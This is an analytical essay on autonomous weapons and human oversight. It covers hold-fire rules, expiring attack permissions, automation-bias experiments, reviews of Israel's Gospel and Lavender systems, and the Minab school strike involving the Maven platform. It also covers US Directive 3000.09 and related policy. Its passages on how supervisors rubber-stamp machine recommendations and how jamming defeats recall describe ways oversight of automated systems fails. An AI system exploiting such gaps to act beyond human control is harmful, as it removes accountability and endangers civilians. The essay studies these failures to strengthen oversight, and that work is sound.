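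*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives an account that both sides can use. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

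Supporters of automation can point out that a trained officer got it wrong even though he had air support, radios and sources that all agreed. Ramos himself writes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But an autonomous weapon that relied on the same three reports would also have found that they agreed, and might well have fired.

He concludes that in close combat on the ground, machines should inform such decisions but never make them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse them. But on a street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. This example supports his conclusion better than the incident does, because in the incident a human's judgement failed. However, the officer in the incident could answer for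 that particular shot, whereas a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can answer for the launch but did not choose the shot.

The officer in Khowst had to apply a standard by judging whether the evidence was good enough, and the error had nothing to do with mercy. A fixed rule against firing near the last known position of any friendly unit might prevent more such errors than a better conscience would, if the positions are up to date.

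### When to abort, wait, ask or return

A machine can hold fire in several ways, and each suits a different kind of problem.

| Response | When it fits | Example in the launcher mission | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort the attack | Something shows that the attack is no longer allowed | The crew raise their hands, or the system loses track of the vehicle | The target may escape |
| Wait | More time could settle the doubt, and the target is not about to do harm | A tarpaulin hides the rear of the vehicle | Fuel and time |
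| Ask a person | The doubt concerns something that sensors cannot settle | The launcher is on a bridge | Delay, and a radio signal that the enemy may detect |
| Return | The assumptions behind the whole mission have failed | Traffic is three times what staff expected, or the camera is faulty | The rest of the mission |

A weapon that waits needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when time runs out. If the rule is to attack, waiting only postpones a doubtful strike. A weapon can abort only if it can still turn away, and it can return only if it can land. If a munition can't land, planners must choose a place where it can come down without doing harm, or disarm it in the air.

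Lieblich objects that a machine cannot just freeze when a situation becomes too complex, because recognising complexity already takes discretion. He is partly right, since a system with no information about the crossing cannot recognise the launcher on the bridge as a hard case. But many triggers for holding fire need no discretion, such as a person within fifty metres, a lost track or a position outside the boundary.

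Suppose a sensible person would hold fire in 20 of every 100 possible attacks. Simple triggers stop 15 of those 20, but also 10 of the other 80. The system then makes 75 attacks, including 5 that a sensible person would not make. That is about 7 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without the triggers. Those 5 are probably cases that nobody thought of in advance, so more triggers of the same kind may not catch them.

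Asking a person is only sometimes worthwhile. The next table uses the earlier scale, on which destroying a launcher scores 1, hitting a lorry scores −19 and holding fire scores 0. In this example, an answer takes ten minutes, and only 60 per cent of the vehicles are still there by then. A careful officer approves attacks on 90 per cent of the launchers and 5 per cent of the lorries.

| System's certainty that it is a launcher | Attack at once | Ask a careful officer | Ask an officer who approves everything |
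|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −11.0 | −0.1 | −6.6 |
| 90% | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 97% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the officer is careful, asking is the best choice when certainty is between about 51 and 98 per cent. Below that range the system should hold fire, and above it the system should attack, because the delay outweighs the benefit of the officer's judgement. At 97 per cent certainty, the vehicle passes the mandate's 95 per cent threshold, but asking is still better than attacking. If the officer approves every request, asking is worse than holding fire at any certainty below 95 per cent. Evidence about supervision is needed to judge whether real officers behave more like the first or the second.

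The figures assume that the launcher does nothing in the meantime. If it is about to fire on the town, ten minutes is too long, and staff must have decided beforehand what the system may do alone.

### When nobody answers

If the mandate reserves decisions about attacking launchers near houses for an officer, the system has to break off when the officer doesn't reply, because treating silence as approval would let the machine make a judgement that the commander withheld from it. It could still attack launchers in open fields, which don't require an officer's approval.

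Without a communications link, the system also cannot receive news from its commander. If two governments agree on a ceasefire while it is searching, the commander cannot call it back. If the chance of such news is 1 per cent in any hour, a two-hour mission has a 2 per cent chance of continuing after it should have stopped, and a twelve-hour mission has an 11 per cent chance.

One remedy is to make the permission to attack expire. The system may attack only while it keeps receiving a signal, say every ten minutes, and otherwise holds fire, so the commander's last decision is never more than about ten minutes old. Lieblich suggests that a system people can adjust up to the last minute may not be autonomous. It would still be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because no one has to make any further choice of target.

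If a weapon's permission to attack expires unless it is renewed, the enemy can disarm the weapon by jamming it. A weapon that continues under its original mandate can keep operating through the jamming, but nobody can recall it. The better default depends on who would suffer from a mistake. A ship's gun that stopped firing when jammed would leave the crew defenceless against missiles, and there are usually few civilians at risk in the air around a warship. A system searching for targets among a thousand lorries should hold fire when it loses contact, unless staff are confident that nothing they might learn in the remaining time would change their minds. That confidence is easier to justify when ten minutes remain than when two hours do.

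### Whether there is a duty to capture

Soldiers may also hold fire to take a prisoner. The bather could hardly resist a patrol that reached the bank before he reached his clothes. Shany and Shereshevsky note that several of the naked-soldier stories involve men the enemy could easily have captured.

The law of armed conflict contains no settled duty to try to capture a healthy enemy who has not surrendered, and no explicit rule requires it. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities. The guidance derived a duty to use the least harmful means, even against lawful targets, from humanity and military necessity. Shany and Shereshevsky report that key states and commentators largely rejected this duty. Lieblich cites a 2006 judgment of Israel's Supreme Court that required forces to arrest civilians taking part in hostilities where possible. Scholars have since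 argued over whether soldiers should have similar protection. Ryan Goodman found an implicit duty to capture in the existing law, and Michael Schmitt disputed it.

If such a duty exists, it affects the choice of weapon. A flying munition can kill the bather or leave him alone, but it cannot capture him. A commander with a patrol near the river would have to consider sending the patrol first. Without the duty, whether to send it is a policy choice, in which the chance to question a prisoner may matter as much as mercy.

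Surrender raises a related problem, because a system that recognises raised hands and flies on has spared the man without capturing him. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that he stays protected only if he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Once the system has left, nobody is there to see whether he picks up his rifle. The system therefore needs another instruction, such as reporting his position and watching him until troops arrive.

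The launcher mission targets vehicles that may have people inside. The mandate could include an instruction to prefer an empty launcher when two launchers have similar military value and attacking either would pose similar danger to civilians. The law does not require this for the soldiers' sake, but it would sacrifice little military advantage. A machine could follow this instruction more easily than it could recognise when a bathing soldier should be spared, though it would fail to detect a driver asleep in the cab.

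## Whether human supervisors exercise real judgement

In the launcher mission, asking an officer before an attack is worth the delay if the officer examines each case, but pointless if the officer approves everything. How carefully a real officer examines cases depends at least as much on working conditions as on character.

### What a supervisor needs

Suppose the system sends an officer a picture of a vehicle with a box drawn around it and the label "launcher, 96 per cent". The officer needs time to look for what might be wrong, such as a load of pipes. The officer also needs information from elsewhere, such as a record of where the vehicle was that morning, because the picture can only show what the system based its label on. An officer who understands the system will know that it confuses pipes with launch tubes, and that the 96 per cent was calculated by assuming a certain number of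 lorries in the area. The officer must also have the authority to refuse, and be able to use it without a superior treating every refusal as a lost target.

Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for missing another. An officer who sees only the system's picture has no independent evidence to check it against, even with an hour to study it.

Inattention affects both officers who approve a machine's recommendations and officers who supervise an autonomous weapon, but in opposite ways. A distracted officer delays an attack if the weapon needs approval for it, but lets the attack go ahead if the weapon will carry it out unless stopped.

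Dorsey warns that people often see errors in decision-support software as harmless because they assume a human reviewer will correct them. Experiments and two recent wars offer some evidence about whether reviewers do.

### Experiments with friendly and enemy aircraft

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when following it would have been better.

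In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After practising on five pictures with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw advice supposedly from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made its advice right or wrong at random.

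Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people too confident in it. People who had judged every practice picture correctly changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got every one wrong.

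The differences are modest, and a changed answer is not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Trusting the adviser was not foolish either, because the researchers had described it as extensively tested, although its advice was no more accurate than a coin toss.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study aged 25 or younger who had attended university. Apart from the practice scores, the table covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check that advice.

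| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures judged correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following wrong advice when they received it | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the AI was right in about half the rounds counted. The predicted chances are more useful because they cover only rounds with wrong advice and allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

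The last row is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which would give about 519 rounds with advice. The paper reports 516, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would be counted as having rejected its advice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

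Algorithm aversion can still lead to deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, in 1988 the combat system of the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and shot the aircraft down.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI help explain the cadets' results, but they did not test this. The cadets were also much better at the task than the civilians, whose practice scores were close to chance. The civilians took the test in 2022, when fewer people had used chatbots, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and none had yet served as an officer.

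If the cadets' result carried over to the launcher mission, an officer who reviewed the 29 vehicles reported after one look would approve attacks on all nine launchers and one or two of the 20 lorries. Launchers would then make up about 84 per cent of the approved targets, compared with 31 per cent of the reported vehicles, but this is still below the 95 per cent threshold. With the civilians' result, launchers would make up about 71 per cent of the approved targets.

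Real supervisors may well do worse than this. Participants in the experiments gave their own answer before they received any advice, whereas an officer who first sees a box marked "launcher" has not yet formed a judgement. Participants also judged only ten pictures, but an officer who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

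The experiments also leave out the error that matters most with an autonomous weapon, which is failing to act when nothing prompts the supervisor. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this error because participants could only accept or reject advice they had received. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon has to notice a mistake that the system has not flagged and stop the attack in time. The Patriot crews of 2003 could intervene but had little time to do so.

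### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of two decision-support systems in Gaza made human review a public controversy. Habsora (the Gospel) searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that appear to belong to the enemy. It recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender, according to Israeli intelligence officers, is a database that marks individual men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

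The Gospel serves a directorate that the Israeli military set up in 2019 because its air force had run out of targets in earlier fighting. A lecturer told the American broadcaster NPR that 20 intelligence officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel produced about 200 in 10 to 12 days. On those figures, daily output rose at least fiftyfold. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the military until 2023, put output at 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, but he may have been describing the whole directorate. Neither account includes the share of recommendations that analysts rejected, which would be better evidence of how well they reviewed them.

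A report on the 2021 fighting by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington research group, found that the Gospel's data included examples of targets but not of things that analysts had examined and ruled out. The military had discarded that intelligence. Software with so few examples of harmless but suspicious-looking buildings is likely to raise false alarms about them, and careful human review matters most in those cases. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since corrected the problem.

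In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender. They said that it had at one point listed as many as 37,000 men, and that the military approved its wide use after finding a sample of the list to be 90 per cent accurate. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another defended the practice, saying that in wartime nobody has time to investigate every junior militant, so officers accept the software's margin of error. Sources also told the magazine that the air force bombed low-ranking men in their homes, which meant that a reviewer's approval could put a whole household at risk.

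If the sample was representative, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 men the software had wrongly marked. One person would need about 206 hours to review the whole list at 20 seconds a name. At ten minutes a name, the review would take about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 26 people on eight-hour days. A staff shortage alone would therefore hardly explain a 20-second check, at least if the reviewers had other evidence to examine.

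The Israeli military denies much of this account. It says that it uses no AI to identify militants or predict who might be one, and it describes the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that the target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions.

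Citing a *Washington Post* investigation of December 2024, Kahn and colleagues also say that the reports of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They make these claims in a brief footnote and do not say how long the checks took. Both explanations could also be true, since commanders could have accepted a lower level of confidence while analysts checked each name quickly.

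Analysts may not have carried out the independent examination that a directive required, and one officer's experience may not reflect what most of them did. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name, what they opened and how often they refused would do much to settle the dispute.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command prepared for the strikes with the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images and other intelligence for planners. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, 20 people using Maven in an American corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Maven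 included Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

On the first morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media report that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

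The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran. By mid-March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, a US official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). Four months after the strike, the administration had still not directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026). The full report had not been published by October 2026. Officials told Bloomberg News that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, but a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Most of what follows therefore comes from anonymous officials who described the findings to Bloomberg.

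The school's land had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes commercial satellite images that show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. NDTV also cites a *New York Times* report that targeting staff used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images unless the staff's images were poorer or older than reported.

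According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped cut the time staff spent on target lists from hours in earlier wars to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians live and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, and no one from those teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials said some staff at Central Command expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence.

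CNN's sources describe a different failure from the one in Bloomberg's account, where people trusted the software to warn them. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Both accounts could be true if different staff or different tools were involved, but they call for different remedies. Staff who trust software too much need to learn its limits, while staff who ignore a warning need more time or a rule that blocks the strike until somebody has dealt with it.

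The table sets out what is known about the software's part.

| Claim | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI helped staff prepare the attacks | Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says AI helped them process information quickly |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Officials say investigators found this, but the Pentagon has not published it |
| A fault in Maven caused the strike | Palantir says there is no evidence of one, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data |
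| Staff ignored automatic alerts | Three of CNN's sources say so |
| An AI system chose the school by itself | Not established, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out |

Cooper also says that humans kept the final decision about what to strike and when. If so, the strike on the school would have satisfied any rule that requires only that a person approve each attack.

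Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (March 2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reported, had accomplished nothing for human rights. Both legal arguments concern what people did with old information, so neither depends on proof that the software failed.

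### Ways to make supervision real

A force could set a minimum review time. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, or seven people at a time for 24 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 42 people at a time, a small fraction of the 2,000 in the 2003 targeting cell. But a minimum time doesn't guarantee real judgement, because a tired officer can look at a file for ten minutes without questioning anything in it.

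A daily cap on the number of targets each person reviews would reduce fatigue and prevent a commander from meeting a higher quota by shortening each review. If one person may review at most 30 targets a day, a commander who wants 1,000 strikes a day needs at least 34 reviewers or has to accept fewer strikes. The commander could still press reviewers to approve targets, so a cap would work best if the reviewers answered to someone else.

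Neither rule would necessarily have saved the school at Minab, because the main database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. A reviewer who took longer would have seen the same label, and so would a second reviewer. A second reviewer adds little without independent evidence. An up-to-date satellite image or a member of a civilian-protection team might have revealed the mistake.

Independence also depends on when reviewers see the machine's opinion. They could record their own first, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best designs for reducing automation bias make people think critically about a recommendation and verify it themselves, while simple explanations can increase misplaced trust.

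A force also needs to know whether its reviewers catch mistakes. The approval rate alone is hard to interpret, because an officer who approves 99 per cent of recommendations may have an excellent system or may have stopped checking them. In training, staff could mix 20 false targets into the reviewer's list and count how many the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects only two provides little protection against the system's mistakes.

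Software can also check targets. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for reasons to rule out a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies. They may catch outdated records that people miss, but they may also lead people to believe again that Maven would notice outdated information, a belief that reportedly contributed to the strike.

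### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think that close supervision is the wrong model. They object that "meaningful human control", which critics of autonomous weapons often demand, assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and that micromanaging gives up much of the advantage of more capable machines. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. In the Australian doctrine they draw on, command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower power to direct how subordinates carry out orders.

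Their model is mission command, which began in the Prussian army about 150 years ago. The commander explains an operation's purpose and intended result and sets the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In the launcher mission, the commander might order an end to the rocket fire on the town before a relief convoy arrives, with very little risk to civilians and the bridge left intact. A human subordinate who found a launcher on the bridge would understand from this order not to attack it there.

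Someone would have to turn a commander's intention into instructions for a machine, or the machine would have to interpret that intention correctly by itself. Mission command also depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and a duty to use initiative within the commander's intent. A machine has no duties, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines meet several of these principles only in some contexts. Their proposal would therefore work better for a system with a narrow mandate than for one that has to interpret a broad order.

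Good command cannot replace checks on particular targets. Even if the commander at the start of the Iran war had had a clear purpose and a strict limit on civilian harm, the database would still have listed the school in Minab as a military site. But the proposal does draw attention to the people who set the conditions for review. Officials blame the Minab strike partly on an order for an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for checks, and on cuts to civilian-protection staff. A junior officer reviewing targets could have changed neither. Rules that cover only the reviewer risk making that officer answer for decisions made much higher up.

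### What slower review costs

Slower review can lead to deaths as well as prevent them. A launcher that escapes while an officer studies its picture may fire on a town an hour later, and troops under attack cannot wait for a second opinion. Dorsey, who is mostly concerned with the risks, accepts that decision-support software can sometimes help protect civilians.

Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 90 real and 10 false. A quick check removes one of the false ones. A slow check removes seven, but 20 of the real targets escape during the check or are rejected by mistake. Compared with the quick check, the slow one prevents six wrongful attacks and gives up 20 lawful ones. It is the better choice if a wrongful attack does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a successful one does good. The mission's 95 per cent threshold implies a ratio of 19, so the slow check is clearly better. After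 the quick check, 91 per cent of the targets left on the list are real, compared with 96 per cent after the slow one, so only the slow check's list would meet the threshold on average.

A force under constant rocket fire might set the ratio much lower, because every launcher that escapes may kill somebody, but it should still ask how accurate the fast system is. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Software has improved since then, so the gap may have narrowed, but at accuracy rates like these, a quick check would risk many errors.

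The argument for speed is weakest for targets that cannot move. If the 90 real targets are buildings, hardly any will escape during a slow check, which mainly takes up staff time. The school in Minab had stood on the same site for years, and analysts had noticed the changes there nearly seven years before the war. The first strikes may have had to land at nearly the same time to achieve surprise, but the reviews could have taken place long before.

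Commanders could keep short reviews for targets that are about to do harm or disappear, and require independent evidence for all others. NATO makes a similar distinction between dynamic and deliberate targeting. Commanders under pressure would have a reason to call more and more targets urgent, so somebody outside the chain of command would have to check those decisions against what the targets were doing at the time.

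## What governments require and where they disagree

The United States has had a public policy on autonomous weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The definitions in the current version, issued in January 2023, distinguish an attack on three launchers at a crossroads from a search for any launchers in an area. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind the aircraft experiments, was running the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office at the time. He called the revision "not a major policy change" and told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

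### What the American directive requires

The directive's central rule is that designers must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, a person must assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The weapon can then operate autonomously, without manual control or a human in the loop. In the launcher mission, a commander who studied the square, wrote a careful mandate and approved the launch could meet this standard even if nobody looked at a single vehicle. Davidovic's minimum is much more demanding, because it requires human judgement to help explain why the weapon hit one target and not another.

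The word "appropriate" in the directive is deliberately vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the right level of judgement varies with the environment. A gun defending a ship against missiles needs less human attention than a weapon searching among lorries. But the directive does not specify how much attention the search needs, so two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same mission.

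The directive sets more specific requirements for the system than for the person. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Before development, officials must verify that the weapon's target selection accounts for risks to everything that is not a target. Before the weapon enters service, someone must be ready to monitor changes in its surroundings or data that could cause failures.

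None of these requirements includes a number. The Department of Defense directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which does not mean never attacking. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains no threshold. Whoever set the launcher mission's 95 per cent figure could cite the directive to justify testing the system, but not to justify the figure.

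Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group must approve them again before they enter service. Whether a weapon is exempt depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it, as variations on the launcher mission show.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that attacks only the launchers an officer has picked out | No | It is semi-autonomous |
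| A system that searches the square for launchers by itself | Yes | People chose a type of target, not particular vehicles |
| The same system, with an officer watching who can stop it | Yes | The exemption for supervised weapons covers only defence |
| A supervised gun that shoots down rockets fired at a manned base | No | It defends people against urgent attacks and targets only objects |
| A system that only jams the launchers' radios | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
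| A version of an approved system with substantially different recognition software | Yes, again | The earlier approval no longer covers it |

Officials approve a weapon for certain targets and surroundings, and do not review each launch. If they had approved the launcher system for open desert, a commander would probably need a new approval to use it in a square with a town and 1,000 lorries. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need, and rockets falling on a town would be an obvious reason to ask for a waiver. A waiver lifts only the reviews, so the directive would still require rigorous testing, but senior officials would no longer have to confirm that it had been done.

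The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to news reports. Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising any offensive ones, but the directive only sets out how officials may approve them and does not list what they have approved. Congress has required a yearly report on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, so its defence committees should know more than the public does.

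### Where the American categories blur

The directive exempts a weapon from senior review if it attacks only a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

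The same thing could happen to the three launchers at the crossroads. If they drive off into fields where 100 lorries are parked, a drone that looks once, with the error rates used for the launcher mission, would on average identify 2.7 launchers correctly and mistake 2 lorries for launchers, so only 57 per cent of its reports would be right. A commander might still call the attack semi-autonomous because an officer selected those three launchers, but the drone must now do the same work as a system that searches for its own targets. A sensible update would treat the selection as expired once the weapon loses sight of the group, or at least once other vehicles could be mistaken for it.

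CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition that delivers the force, while software that directs many drones at once increasingly chooses the targets. It says the definition should cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, wherever it runs. Suppose a headquarters computer searched drone video of the square, chose a vehicle and sent its coordinates to a guided bomb. The bomb would be an ordinary one that flies to a fixed point, but no person would have chosen the vehicle.

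The directive arguably covers this case already, because a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the target. Saying so explicitly would close a loophole. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should then apply to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That is much broader than their own definition and could bring in decision-support software such as Maven, which recommends targets to people. There may be good reasons to test that software just as strictly, including the school in Minab, but a rule about weapons that act alone would need rewriting to do it well.

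### New doctrine and an overdue update

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. It did not announce the change or publish the document, which is unclassified, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from present systems, in which "a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and progress by adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

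In the launcher mission, an officer's inattention would then let a mistaken attack on a lorry go ahead instead of delaying it.

The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Its new material on reducing civilian harm appeared soon after the Minab strike, though Bloomberg could not establish whether the war had influenced it. The new chapter does not authorise a weapon by itself, because doctrine guides staff in their work and the directive controls which weapons may enter service.

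A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may accurately describe current practice, but the directive does not require a human in the loop, and senior officials could approve a system without one under the existing policy.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. It does not specify what must change, and its general aims are in tension. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take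 corrective action as needed. If a new directive applied that definition strictly to weapons, the launcher system would have to stop attacking whenever jamming cut it off from its commander. If the Pentagon focused on removing barriers, it might drop one of the two senior reviews.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or reduces human judgement over the use of force.

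The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and in early December the latest public version of the directive was still the one from January 2023. The Pentagon may have issued a new one without announcing it, as it did with the doctrine. Even so, the secretary must by law notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and give the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

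Congress may add requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has approved draft rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The House version of the defence bill is less detailed and would require the Pentagon to update its directive. It is uncertain whether Congress will pass either text.

The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to nominate its first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 and want the command to begin operating by 1 October. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass the legislation officials seek.

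Written requirements also need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four of the 10 said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach staff the guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. For most projects the principles are only a memo, but Directive 3000.09 makes consistency with the responsible-AI strategy a condition for approving an autonomous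 weapon that uses AI, so the three senior officials would have to rely on someone who had checked for it.

Anthropic, whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department in February 2026 because it considered the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. The June memorandum does not name the company, but it orders agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which troops depend. Under that rule, a company that sold the launcher system's recognition software would have to raise any objections before the sale, because it could not switch the software off later in protest at a mission.

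### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from Britain's defence ministry, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide that involvement by supervising a system in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The mandate for the launcher mission is a set of such limits, so the British policy, like the American one, could permit the mission without a radio link. Someone would still have to judge whether these limits were enough for an area with 1,000 lorries.

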